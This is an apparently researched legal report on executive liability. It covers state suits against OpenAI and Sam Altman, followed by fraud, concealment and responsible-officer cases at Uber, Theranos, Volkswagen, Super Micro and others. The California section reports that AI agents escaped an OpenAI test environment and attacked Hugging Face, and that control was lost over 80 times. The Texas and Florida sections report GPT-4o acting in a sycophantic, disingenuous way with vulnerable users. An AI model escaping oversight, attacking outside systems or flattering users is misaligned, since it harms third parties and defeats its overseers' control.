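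Like Florida's complaint, Texas's accuses OpenAI of building its value on "a web of deceit and the exploitation of users" and opens with Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reported that Ashley Keller, a private attorney listed as one of Florida's lawyers on its complaint, also represents Texas. The similar wording is therefore weak evidence that the two states investigated Altman separately and reached the same view. Klibanoff also reported that Ken Paxton, the attorney general who brought the Texas case, was running for the US Senate with financial support from Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI.

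Texas mainly accuses OpenAI and Altman of failing to warn of ChatGPT's dangers, exaggerating its reliability and not checking users' ages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). The state makes these accusations against the two as a group, but to win against Altman it will have to separate his actions from OpenAI's. It wants up to $10,000 for each violation of the Deceptive Trade Practices Act and the surrender of the defendants' gains. It also wants a ban on offering ChatGPT to minors in Texas and a requirement that a court-approved evaluator clear each new model before its release there.

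OpenAI told Smalley that it works with experts to improve ChatGPT and reduce risks, and that it wants safety rules "that apply to the entire AI industry - not just one company". The statement does not address the claims against Altman. Bot Mutiny noted the day after the filing that no court had ruled on any of them.

The Canadian province of British Columbia has also sued Altman, alleging that OpenAI could have prevented a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge by telling the police how the attacker had been using ChatGPT. It filed in federal court in San Francisco, which avoids a dispute over jurisdiction. To hold Altman liable for that failure under ordinary tort rules, the province would have to connect him with the decision not to call the police. His part in launching the model would not be enough on its own.

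### How strong is the case against Altman?

According to the allegation about GPT-4o, safety staff told Altman that they needed more time, he refused in order to beat Google, and OpenAI kept assuring parents that the product was safe. If this is true, Altman did far more than hold a senior position, because he personally made the decision at issue in the negligence claim, which was to release a product without enough testing. The families suing Zuckerberg could not point to so direct a link.

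The consumer protection claims may require even less. According to *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, in the legal newsletter theinnovationattorney, Florida's statute covers officers who directed or knowingly permitted a deceptive practice. Courts in Florida and Texas also look to federal decisions on the Federal Trade Commission Act. If they adopt the commission's test for individuals, Altman could be liable for any ChatGPT marketing that he had authority over and knew was misleading, even if he wrote none of it.

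Altman's lawyers can argue that running a company does not mean taking part in everything it does. The allegation that he chose which features to release would, in some sense, be true of many chief executives. Choosing a launch date is also an ordinary business decision, and he could say that he weighed conflicting advice and decided that a week of testing was enough. That answer would be much weaker if staff had warned him about a specific danger to users.

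He can also argue that his public statements were opinions. Courts often treat vague boasts as sales talk that no reasonable customer takes literally, and "Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" may qualify. In April 2025 he told a conference that OpenAI learns to build safe systems by releasing them while "the stakes are relatively low". Florida presents this as proof of recklessness, but it is a view about how to make AI safe, not a promise that ChatGPT was safe. His public warnings about AI help to show that he knew about risks, but they also make it hard to accuse him of hiding those risks. The warnings mostly concerned human extinction, engineered diseases and hacking, so they show little about what he knew of the risks to suicidal teenagers.

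This defence may be less useful in Texas. *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (Bracewell and Syed, 2026) explains that the attorney general reads the state's law to cover old, obscure or subjective statements, even if no consumer relied on them or was harmed. This is the interpretation of an official who brings such cases, and the judge in this one may not accept it.

Causation is the hardest issue in the claims over deaths. The model's design, a long series of conversations and the user's act, which in some cases was murder, all came between Altman's decision and a death. The plaintiffs would have to show that more testing would have found the flaw and that OpenAI would then have fixed it. Florida's complaint lists five people who used GPT-4o "to devastating effect", including Adam Raine but not the Florida State gunman. It also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o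 had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI was describing an update from late April 2025, about two weeks after Raine died.

Florida and Texas can avoid much of the difficulty of proving causation by focusing on penalties. A business can break a consumer protection law by misleading people, even if nobody is injured. The states could therefore win penalties from Altman without proving that he caused any deaths, whereas the Raines must prove causation to win damages for their son's death.

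### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, as reported in ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026), but did not name Altman or any other executive. The case is about OpenAI's research, not ChatGPT's conversations. In July 2026, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software online.

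The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that hundreds of agents took part and that the attack lasted about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards from the experimental models and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents were getting out. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later. The company has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. California accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices, creating a public nuisance, and misleading the public about how closely it supervised such tests.

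Causation is simpler here than in the chatbot cases, because no user chose to attack Hugging Face, but personal participation is harder to prove. A plaintiff would have to find out who approved the tests, who decided to run them without the usual safeguards, and whether that person knew that the environment could fail. If the warnings stayed with the engineers, the chief executive did not knowingly take part. Poor monitoring at OpenAI would make it easier for Altman to say that nobody told him.

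California's law on unfair business practices also makes it difficult to hold individuals liable. In *Emery v. Visa* (2002), a state appeal court held that liability depends on a defendant's personal participation in the unlawful practice and "unbridled control" over it, so a defendant is not liable merely because someone else broke the law. This may be one reason the state named only the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the group's two main organisations, as defendants. The complaint also lists 100 unnamed defendants, called "Does", a standard practice in California that allows a plaintiff to add people later if evidence against them emerges.

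Evidence of what Altman knew will be easier to find for any later incident. On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general (2026) wrote to him by name about the attack, saying that OpenAI's failure to ensure the safety of its products posed an imminent risk. Later that month Alabama demanded information from the company as part of an investigation announced in the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Neither the letter nor the demand shows what he knew in July. But if agents escaped again because of a weakness described in those letters, he could no longer say he had not been warned.

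## Deliberate crimes: fraud, concealment and smuggling by technology managers

A common claim is that executives are usually convicted of deceiving someone or breaking a specific prohibition, and seldom of causing the harm that made their company notorious. This may be because, for most serious crimes, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt what an executive knew or intended. Several of the best-known technology cases fit the claim, but two others, at eBay and France Télécom, do not. A handful of prominent cases cannot show how common each outcome is.

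| Company | Underlying harm | Crimes proved against individuals | Most senior person convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Theft of drivers' and passengers' data | Obstructing a federal inquiry and hiding a felony | Chief security officer |
| Theranos | Unreliable blood tests | Fraud on investors and, for one executive, on patients too | Chief executive |
| Volkswagen | Illegal air pollution | Fraud, conspiracy and a Clean Air Act offence | Chief executive of Audi, a subsidiary |
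| Super Micro | Alleged supply of restricted AI chips to China | Conspiracies to smuggle and to break export controls | A contractor, so far |
| eBay | Harassment of a married couple | Stalking and witness tampering | Senior director of security |
| France Télécom | Severe distress among staff, including suicides | Harassment through company policy | Chief executive |

### Why deceit is easier to prove than harm

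The usual American fraud charge is wire fraud. It requires a scheme, successful or not, to obtain money or property through lies about something important, an intent to defraud, and the use of a phone call, email or other electronic communication between states or countries.

Suppose the chief executive of the heater company had told investors that the product had passed every safety test. A prosecutor could ask a jury to compare that statement with the engineer's warning email. Reckless homicide would be harder to prove than fraud, because it also depends on causation and awareness of the danger.

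Some harms have no matching crime. No general federal law in the United States makes it a crime for a company to protect its customers' data badly, but lying to an agency that is investigating the matter is a felony. Similarly, prosecutors in export control cases need to prove a deliberate unlicensed export, but not that the buyer used the goods to hurt anyone. Tobacco managers have gone to prison for smuggling cigarettes rather than for the deaths smoking caused.

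### How Uber's security chief hid a data breach

Uber had already suffered one serious data breach when it hired Joe Sullivan as chief security officer in 2015. The year before, a hacker had found a login key in public code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The key opened Uber's private storage on Amazon's servers, which held sensitive information about tens of thousands of drivers. The FTC began investigating how Uber protected data and whether it had misled people about that protection.

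Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, became closely involved in Uber's response. According to Judge McKeown's appeal opinion in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025), he presented to FTC staff, testified about encryption and supervised at least two of the company's official statements.

In October 2016 hackers got into Uber's private GitHub account, found the same kind of key and downloaded the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. The data was not encrypted. Sullivan learned of the breach in November, about ten days after testifying, and events then unfolded as follows:

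1. Sullivan and a group of colleagues tracked down the hackers and pressed them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. It described the theft as research under Uber's "bug bounty" programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws.
2. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in return for their signatures and a promise to delete the data. The agreement omitted the fact that they had downloaded any.
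3. Sullivan told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed. He did not tell Uber's general counsel, although he told other employees that he had.
4. He approved new statements assuring the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted.
5. In autumn 2017 he told Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, that the hackers had downloaded nothing. Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, fired him and made the breach public.

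In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of two crimes. The first was obstructing a proceeding before a federal agency. The prosecution had to prove that a proceeding was pending, that Sullivan knew about it, and that he intentionally and corruptly tried to influence, obstruct or impede it. The FTC inquiry was pending and Sullivan's own testimony showed that he knew about it, so the main dispute was about his purpose.

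The second crime, misprision of a felony, means hiding a serious crime that someone else has committed. Prosecutors had to prove that the hackers had completed a felony, that Sullivan knew this and knew that the crime carried more than a year in prison, and that he concealed it and did not report it. Staying silent about a crime is not enough, because the statute requires both concealment and failure to report, although McKeown's summary joins the two with "or".

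Prosecutors did not accuse Sullivan of the theft in either charge, and Uber was the victim of the felony he hid. They also did not have to prove that any driver lost money because he kept it secret.

Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but in May 2023 the trial judge gave Sullivan three years' probation, a $50,000 fine and 200 hours of community service. The judge said he was lenient partly because the case was the first of its kind, and warned that security chiefs convicted in future should expect prison.

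### Sullivan's appeal and the question about Kalanick

Sullivan lost his appeal in March 2025, and the court issued an amended opinion that November. He argued that he personally had no duty to tell the FTC about the breach. McKeown answered that Uber did have such a duty, and that a person who wilfully causes someone else to commit an offence is also guilty of it. She reasoned that if the jury found that Sullivan withheld information to influence the inquiry, it must realistically also have found that he made Uber break its duty. The court therefore did not decide whether an executive with no duty to speak can obstruct an inquiry by silence alone.

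Sullivan also argued that the agreement with the hackers had retroactively authorised their access, so there was no felony to hide. The court held that a hacker must have permission at the moment of access. Otherwise, McKeown noted, hackers could steal data, then demand both a ransom and retroactive permission. A year after the hack, Sullivan still called the hackers "unauthorized" in an email to Khosrowshahi.

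Finally, Sullivan argued that the trial judge should have told the jury expressly that the law requires a link, or nexus, between the defendant's conduct and the proceeding. Both sides accepted this requirement, but McKeown held that the standard instructions already implied it. In their *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2026), government lawyers Sauer, Duva and Laing opposed a further appeal. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 29 June 2026 (*Order List*, 2026).

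Evidence in the case showed that Kalanick, Uber's chief executive, knew about the breach and the agreement with the hackers, but prosecutors never charged him. Sullivan, who was convicted, had argued that he could not have caused Uber's silence because he had told Kalanick. The court rejected this argument, so telling the boss does not excuse an executive who then helps to mislead an agency.

The evidence against Kalanick also differed from the evidence against Sullivan, who had testified to the FTC and approved statements that he had reason to know were false. To convict Kalanick of obstruction, prosecutors would have had to prove that he too meant to interfere with the inquiry, and knowing about the payment does not prove that. Uber avoided prosecution in July 2022 by admitting that its staff had failed to report the breach and agreeing to cooperate in the case against Sullivan.

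### Why the SolarWinds case collapsed

After Sullivan's conviction, many security chiefs feared that they would become scapegoats for any breach. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what American public companies tell investors, later brought a civil case against Tim Brown, the security chief at the software company SolarWinds. The case seemed to justify their fear until most of it failed.

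In 2020 investigators discovered that hackers working for a foreign government had compromised Orion, a SolarWinds product for managing computer networks. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the hackers used this attack, known as Sunburst, to get into the systems of many public companies and government agencies. The SEC sued SolarWinds and Brown in October 2023, alleging that the company had advertised strict controls on passwords and access while Brown and his colleagues privately described serious weaknesses.

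In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the claims. He held that the SEC was relying on hindsight when it challenged the company's first announcements about Sunburst, and he rejected its theory that a law on accounting controls covers cybersecurity in general. As the law firm Parker Poe explains in *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025), a narrow set of fraud claims against Brown survived, concerning a statement about security on the company's website.

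The SEC dropped those claims too on 20 November 2025. In its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC described the dismissal as "in the exercise of its discretion" and said it does not necessarily reflect the agency's position on other cases. The dismissal was with prejudice, so the SEC cannot bring the same claims again. In exchange, SolarWinds and Brown gave up any claim for their legal fees. The law firm Freshfields found the reversal striking because the agency had earlier said it would go to trial.

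No court decided whether Brown had misled anyone, and the SEC did not sue any executive above him. The case against Brown was weaker than the one against Sullivan, who concealed a particular theft from an agency that was already asking about the same kind of security failure. The SEC accused Brown over general descriptions of security published long before anyone discovered the attack, and it is harder to show that such descriptions were lies.

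### Theranos and the difference between investors and patients

The two Theranos trials allow an unusually clear comparison between two executives, although Theranos was not a large technology company. Elizabeth Holmes was its founder and chief executive. Ramesh Balwani was its president and, for much of the period, her romantic partner. They said its machines could run many kinds of blood test on a few drops from a finger. The machines could perform only a small number, and Theranos ran many tests on other manufacturers' equipment. Some patients received badly wrong results, including one who was led to believe she was losing a pregnancy.

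Prosecutors charged both executives with defrauding investors and defrauding patients. The two had separate trials before the same judge, with these results:

| Charges | Holmes, January 2022 | Balwani, July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Defrauding investors | Guilty on four counts, no verdict on three | Guilty on all counts |
| Defrauding patients | Not guilty on all four counts | Guilty on all counts |
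| Prison sentence | 11 years and 3 months | 12 years and 11 months |

Holmes had dealt with investors herself, so jurors could compare what she told investors with what she knew. She admitted in court that she had added drug companies' logos to reports those companies had not written or approved. Investors also received revenue forecasts that bore little relation to what Theranos was earning.

Most of the patients had never heard from Holmes. They had bought their tests through doctors or at Walgreens pharmacies, and the prosecution had to connect those purchases to a scheme by Holmes to take their money through deceit. A wrong test result did not prove that she meant to cheat the person who paid for it. One juror later told reporters that Holmes had seemed a step removed from the patients.

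Balwani oversaw Theranos's laboratory operations. In a 2014 message to Holmes he described one of the laboratories as a disaster zone, and in another message he wrote that he was "responsible for everything at Theranos". His role and these messages made it easier to argue that he knew the company was selling unreliable tests. But Holmes had received the 2014 message too, and two juries can disagree about similar evidence, so the verdicts do not prove that Balwani knew more than she did about the danger to patients.

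The comparison is also limited because the patient charges, including those on which Balwani was convicted, were fraud charges about obtaining money for tests that did not work as advertised. Neither jury had to decide whether an executive was guilty of injuring anyone, and the judge restricted what patients could say about the emotional effect of their results.

An appeal court upheld both executives' convictions in February 2025. Balwani then asked the Supreme Court to hear his case, arguing that the appeal court had used the wrong legal test for his claim that prosecutors left false testimony from investors uncorrected (Law360, *Balwani Takes Theranos Conviction Challenge To Justices*). By early October 2026 the justices had declined to hear it (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*).

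Prosecutors proved that the two leaders of Theranos knew about the deception. The company had about 800 employees at its peak, and the two spoke to investors and made the main decisions themselves. At a company with hundreds of thousands of employees, the people who know about a deception may be many levels below the people who run the business.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

American regulators exposed Volkswagen's diesel fraud in September 2015. The company had installed software in about 11 million cars worldwide that recognised official emissions tests and switched on the full pollution controls only while a test lasted. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs.

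The company pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. Two employees went to prison there. James Liang, an engineer who helped develop the software, received 40 months. Oliver Schmidt, who managed the company's environmental office in Michigan and later misled regulators about the cars, received seven years. Both admitted conspiracy, and Schmidt also admitted an offence under the Clean Air Act. Prosecutors did not charge either man with injuring people through pollution.

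US prosecutors charged Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive until the scandal broke, with conspiracy and wire fraud in an indictment made public in May 2018. They allege that employees told him about the cheating at a meeting in July 2015 and that he agreed to continue hiding it from regulators. He has not been tried in the United States because Germany does not extradite its citizens there.

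German prosecutors also charged Winterkorn with fraud, market manipulation and false testimony to a parliamentary committee. He denied the charges. His trial opened in Braunschweig in September 2024 but soon stopped after he had an accident at home. By May 2025 the court had suspended the proceedings without a verdict because of his health.

That month the same court convicted four other former managers and engineers of fraud. The former head of diesel development received four and a half years in prison, and a former head of drive electronics two years and seven months. The most senior of the four, Heinz-Jakob Neusser, who had led development for the Volkswagen brand, received a suspended sentence of one year and three months.

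The highest-ranking person convicted was Rupert Stadler, the former chief executive of Audi and a member of the Volkswagen group's management board. In 2023 a Munich court gave him a suspended sentence of a year and nine months and ordered him to pay €1.1 million. He confessed that after the scandal broke he had let Audi continue selling cars that he recognised might have been manipulated. He did not admit to ordering the software.

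Under German criminal law, someone who recognises a possible result and accepts it can be treated as having intended it. This helped prosecutors, who could prove fraud without showing that Stadler knew for certain which cars contained the software. His conviction also concerned whether to stop selling the cars, which was a later and simpler decision than the engineers' original one.

Courts have found guilty knowledge among engineers, department heads and the head of a major subsidiary in the Volkswagen group. It is still only an allegation against Winterkorn, the group's chief executive. His case has stalled because of extradition rules and illness, not because a court found the evidence too weak.

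### The Super Micro smuggling case

Prosecutors in New York have charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a more senior figure than Sullivan, with breaking a specific prohibition. Liaw co-founded Super Micro Computer, a Californian maker of AI servers, in 1993. He was its senior vice president for business development and a board member when US authorities arrested him on 19 March 2026, according to Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

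The indictment also charges Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors allege that from about October 2023 the men conspired to send servers containing advanced Nvidia chips to China without the required licences. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) puts the value of the technology at about $2.5 billion.

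The group allegedly supplied the servers to customers in China by selling them to a company in Southeast Asia, which passed them on. When inspectors wanted to see the machines, the group allegedly showed them "dummy" servers. They allegedly used a hair dryer to attach serial numbers (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). In December 2025 Sun allegedly lied to a Commerce Department officer during an inspection of servers that had already gone to China.

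A criminal conviction for breaking export controls requires a wilful violation, meaning that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. Misunderstanding a complicated rule is therefore a defence, but someone who builds fake servers to show an inspector will find it much harder to claim. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the chips strengthened China's armed forces, although fear of that is a main reason for the controls.

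The three defendants are now in different positions:

- Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. A judge is due to sentence him in September 2027.
- Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial, originally planned for November 2026, is due to begin in March 2027.
- Chang has not appeared in court. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described him as a fugitive.

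The trial was delayed after Liaw's lawyer revealed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, a formal demand for evidence in a criminal investigation. The lawyer said the company's response might include documents important to the defence (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). Sun pleaded guilty as part of a deal with prosecutors. His plea does not prove Liaw's guilt, but he would be an important witness if he testified about who gave the instructions.

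So far, only a contractor has been proven to have known of the scheme. Super Micro is not a defendant and says it is a victim. In May its chief executive, Charles Liang, told analysts that nobody at the company except the three accused had taken part, although the board's investigation was still under way. That investigation ended in August and found no evidence that any current member of senior management had known of the scheme.

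The word "current" excludes Liaw and anyone else who had left by then. *Ex-Super Micro exec married to Nvidia's former sales chief* (Gerut, 2026) reports that shareholders allege Cenly Chen, a senior executive who left at the end of April, controlled the supply of Nvidia chips and so must have known where they went. Chen and Super Micro deny that she controlled the supply. As of 20 November 2026, prosecutors had not named the company or Liang as a target.

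### When the harm itself is the crime

Managers at eBay went to prison for harassing Ina and David Steiner, a married couple in Massachusetts whose newsletter eBay's leaders thought was unfairly critical. In August 2019, members of the company's security team sent the couple live cockroaches, a bloody pig mask and a funeral wreath. They also threatened the Steiners online, and some travelled to the couple's town to follow them.

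Seven former eBay employees and contractors pleaded guilty. James Baugh, the senior director of safety and security, received 57 months in prison, and David Harville, another security director, received two years. The main crime was stalking, which covers conduct intended to harass or intimidate that causes serious emotional distress or could be expected to. Baugh also admitted tampering with witnesses and falsifying records, because the team had lied to the police and destroyed evidence. These charges for deceit were in addition to the charges for the harm itself. Proving causation was not a problem, since the managers had picked their victims and organised the deliveries.

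Devin Wenig, eBay's chief executive at the time, was not charged. He had messaged Steve Wymer, the company's communications chief, about Ina Steiner: "If we are ever going to take her down..now is the time." Wymer told Baugh he wanted to "see ashes". Baugh's lawyers argued that he had acted under pressure from his superiors.

Wenig denied knowing about the campaign, and eBay's internal investigation found no evidence that he had known of it in advance or authorised it. His message could mean that he wanted a fierce public relations response. To convict him of stalking, prosecutors would have needed evidence that he intended something like what the security team did. Neither Wenig nor Wymer was charged. The most senior person proven to have known about the campaign was the head of security, about two levels below the chief executive. In January 2024 eBay agreed to pay a $3 million criminal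 penalty under a deal that let it avoid a conviction.

France Télécom, the telephone company now called Orange, is a stronger exception because its former chief executive, Didier Lombard, was convicted. Between 2006 and 2008 his management wanted 22,000 employees to leave, but many had the job protection of civil servants. Managers pressured staff with forced transfers and other measures, and a number of employees killed themselves. In 2019 a Paris court convicted Lombard and two other senior executives of harassment. France's highest court for criminal cases upheld the convictions of Lombard and his former deputy in January 2025. Lombard's final sentence was a suspended year in prison and a €15,000 fine.

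French law makes it a crime to harass employees by degrading their working conditions, and the courts held that a company-wide policy can amount to harassment even if the executive never met the victims. The policy came from the top of the company, and Lombard had promoted the job cuts himself, so prosecutors did not have to trace a hidden instruction down through the company. They also did not have to prove that he had caused any particular suicide, as they would have for manslaughter.

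## Conviction without knowledge: the responsible corporate officer doctrine in food and drugs

American food and drug law makes an exception to the usual need to prove a guilty state of mind. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a court can convict an executive who had the power to prevent certain violations and failed to do so, even if the executive knew nothing about them. The offence is a misdemeanour with a maximum prison sentence of one year. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in two cases, one about a drug wholesaler and the other about rats in a supermarket's warehouse.

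### The drug wholesaler Joseph Dotterweich

Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of Buffalo Pharmacal, a company that bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them to customers. Prosecutors charged him and the company under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. The Act forbids shipping drugs across state lines if they are adulterated (for example, contaminated or weaker than they should be) or misbranded (such as sold under a misleading label). The jury could not reach a verdict on the company but convicted Dotterweich on three counts. He received a $500 fine on each count and 60 days' probation.

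An appeals court reversed Dotterweich's conviction, reasoning that the "person" who had shipped the drugs was the company, so he could be guilty only if the company was a sham. The U.S. Supreme Court restored the conviction by a 5–4 vote in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943).

Justice Felix Frankfurter's majority opinion starts from the Act's wording, which makes "any person" who ships such drugs guilty of a misdemeanour and does not mention knowledge. A company can ship drugs only through the people who work for it, and by long tradition everyone responsible for a misdemeanour is equally guilty. A 1906 law had covered individuals, and Congress passed the 1938 Act to make the rules stricter. Frankfurter thought that if only companies could be guilty, dishonest ones would treat the fines as a licence fee.

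He admitted that this could be hard on people who did not know they were doing wrong. But somebody had to bear the risk of bad drugs, and Congress had placed it on those who could at least find out about the danger, rather than on customers who could not protect themselves.

Frankfurter wrote that the offence covers everyone with "a responsible share" in the forbidden transaction, but he did not define that share, leaving the question to "the good sense of prosecutors", judges and juries. Justice Frank Murphy objected that nobody had shown that Dotterweich even knew of the shipments. He thought that guilt is personal, and that courts should not attribute it to someone because of their job unless Congress has clearly told them to.

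### John Park and the rats

John Park was president and chief executive of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 FDA inspectors spent 12 days at another warehouse, in Baltimore. They found mouse droppings in the meat room, gaps under the doors large enough to let rodents in, and a gnawed hole in a bale of lime Jello. The agency wrote to Park again in January 1972. When the inspectors returned in March, the warehouse was cleaner, but rodents were still getting at some of the food.

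Prosecutors brought five charges against both Acme and Park. Acme pleaded guilty, but Park went to trial and was the only defence witness. He testified that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates". After the January letter he had consulted the company's vice-president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was investigating and would fix the problem. Park did not believe he could have done anything more useful.

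His answers in cross-examination weakened this defence. He accepted that he was responsible for any result in the company, that he had received the 1970 letter, and that mostly the same people handled sanitation in both cities. The prosecutor told the jury that Park's system had failed three times and that it was Park's job to change it. The jury convicted him on every count, and the judge fined him $50 per count, or $250 in total.

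An appeal court ordered a new trial because the jury might have convicted Park without finding that he had done anything wrong. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that being chief executive is not enough for guilt. But he wrote that the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gives people with authority over food a duty to look for violations and correct them, and above all to put measures in place that prevent them. Failing in that duty is itself the wrong, so prosecutors do not have to prove any other misconduct.

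After *Park*, the prosecution has to prove three things beyond reasonable doubt:

1. A violation of the Act took place, such as the storage of food where rodents could contaminate it.
2. The executive's position gave him or her the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or to correct it promptly.
3. The executive failed to do so.

An executive can argue in defence that preventing the violation was impossible. The executive must first produce some evidence of this, and the prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that prevention was possible. Park's lawyers never asked the trial judge to explain this defence to the jury. It might not have helped him, because Burger noted that even if a chief executive could not control daily conditions in 874 shops, he might still be able to keep 16 warehouses to elementary standards of cleanliness.

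Delegation is therefore a weak defence, though not a hopeless one. Park had told the jury that he was entitled to rely on his staff, so the Supreme Court allowed the 1970 letter as evidence that he already had reason to doubt them. The prosecution did not need the letter to show that he knew about the rats in Baltimore. An executive who has had no such warning, and whose system for preventing violations has worked before, would have a stronger defence.

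### Strict liability or negligence?

Judges still disagree about how much fault the doctrine requires. Burger wrote that it involves "some measure of blameworthiness" but did not say how much. Justice Potter Stewart thought the majority had described negligence, a standard he accepted. He dissented because the trial judge had not explained that standard to the jury, telling them only that Park was guilty if he had "a responsible relation to the situation". Stewart considered this instruction circular because it in effect told jurors to find Park guilty if they concluded that he was guilty.

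An executive who took every reasonable precaution would be acquitted under a negligence standard, but convicted under strict liability unless prevention had been impossible. In 1948 the Senate voted to limit the crime to wilful or grossly negligent violations, but Congress dropped the amendment before the bill became law. That history suggests that conviction does not require gross negligence, but it leaves open whether it requires ordinary negligence.

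The disagreement hardly mattered while penalties were as small as Park's $250 fine, but it became more important when officials began ending executives' careers and judges began sending executives to prison.

### The Purdue Frederick executives

In 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company pleaded guilty to felony misbranding of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller. Its employees, intending to defraud or mislead, had promoted the drug as less addictive and less prone to abuse than other painkillers. Three executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanour misbranding: Michael Friedman, the president; Paul Goldenheim, the chief medical officer; and Howard Udell, the chief lawyer.

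The three men admitted that they had the responsibility and authority to prevent the false claims or correct them promptly, as the D.C. Circuit explained in *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012). They did not admit to making or approving any of the claims, which the prosecution attributed to unnamed employees.

Each man received a $5,000 fine, three years' probation and 400 hours of community service. The court also ordered them to give up a total of about $34.5 million in pay from Purdue. The company paid a $500,000 fine and about $600 million in other sums.

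The most lasting penalty came from the health department, not the court. Several months after the convictions, the department's inspector general excluded the three executives from federal health programmes, including Medicare and Medicaid, for 20 years. These programmes do not pay for goods or services that an excluded person provides, so most health companies cannot afford to employ one. *When the Punishment Does Not Fit the Crime* (2016), a law review article, calls the exclusion "essentially a death sentence for their careers".

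The normal exclusion for such a misdemeanour is three years, but the department can extend it for aggravating factors. The inspector general cut the men's exclusion from 20 years to 15 because they had helped the authorities to combat abuse of OxyContin. An appeals board then cut it to 12 because it found no evidence that the misbranding had harmed patients. That finding looks strange now, after years of litigation over the drug's part in the opioid epidemic.

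The executives sued the department, arguing that the exclusion law covers a "misdemeanor relating to fraud" but their crime required no proof of fraud or of any guilty state of mind. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, rejected this argument. Senior Judge Douglas Ginsburg reasoned that the phrase refers to what happened in a particular case, and that Purdue's misbranding had been fraudulent. But he found that the department had not properly explained why the exclusion should last 12 years, and the court sent the case back to the department to reconsider.

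Another member of the D.C. Circuit panel, Judge Stephen Williams, was troubled by the link to fraud. He noted that proof of a guilty mind was "conspicuously missing" from the three convictions. His concern is serious because prosecutors had used a doctrine that did not require them to prove the executives were dishonest, and the department then imposed a penalty designed for people connected with dishonesty.

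### From fines to prison at Synthes and Quality Egg

None of the Purdue executives went to prison, but four managers of Synthes, a medical device maker, did. Synthes and its subsidiary Norian had trained surgeons to use a bone cement in spinal operations, a use the FDA had not approved, and had collected the results without permission to run a clinical trial. Three patients died during surgery. In 2009 the managers, including the president of the North American business, pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers. A federal judge in Philadelphia sentenced them in 2011 to between five and nine months in prison.

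Prosecutors in the Synthes case alleged that the managers had known about the unauthorised trials, although the misdemeanour did not require them to prove it, so the case was not a pure example of guilt without knowledge. The dispute over prison became sharper in a case about contaminated eggs, because the prosecution accepted that those defendants had not known about the contamination.

Austin "Jack" DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with about five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. In 2010 a salmonella outbreak that officials traced to Quality Egg made an estimated 56,000 Americans ill. FDA inspectors found live and dead rodents in the laying areas and manure piled to the rafters of one building. The company's eggs tested positive for salmonella at about 39 times the national rate.

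The company pleaded guilty to shipping adulterated eggs, selling eggs with false labels and bribing a government inspector. The DeCosters pleaded guilty only to the misdemeanour. They admitted that they had enough authority to prevent the sale of contaminated eggs if they had known about the contamination. In 2015 the trial judge fined each of them $100,000 and sentenced them to three months in prison.

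The judge relied on evidence that the DeCosters had ignored warnings. Tests of their Iowa hens and barns had come back positive for salmonella since 2006, and increasingly often. The DeCosters had already eliminated salmonella at other farms in Maine by following experts' advice, and had hired the same experts for Iowa. Yet the company tested its eggs only once before July 2010, when a restaurant in Minnesota had an outbreak. The judge also found that the DeCosters knew employees had deceived and bribed inspectors.

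The DeCosters had agreed that the judge could find the facts for sentencing on the civil standard of proof, so nobody had to prove beyond reasonable doubt how careless they were.

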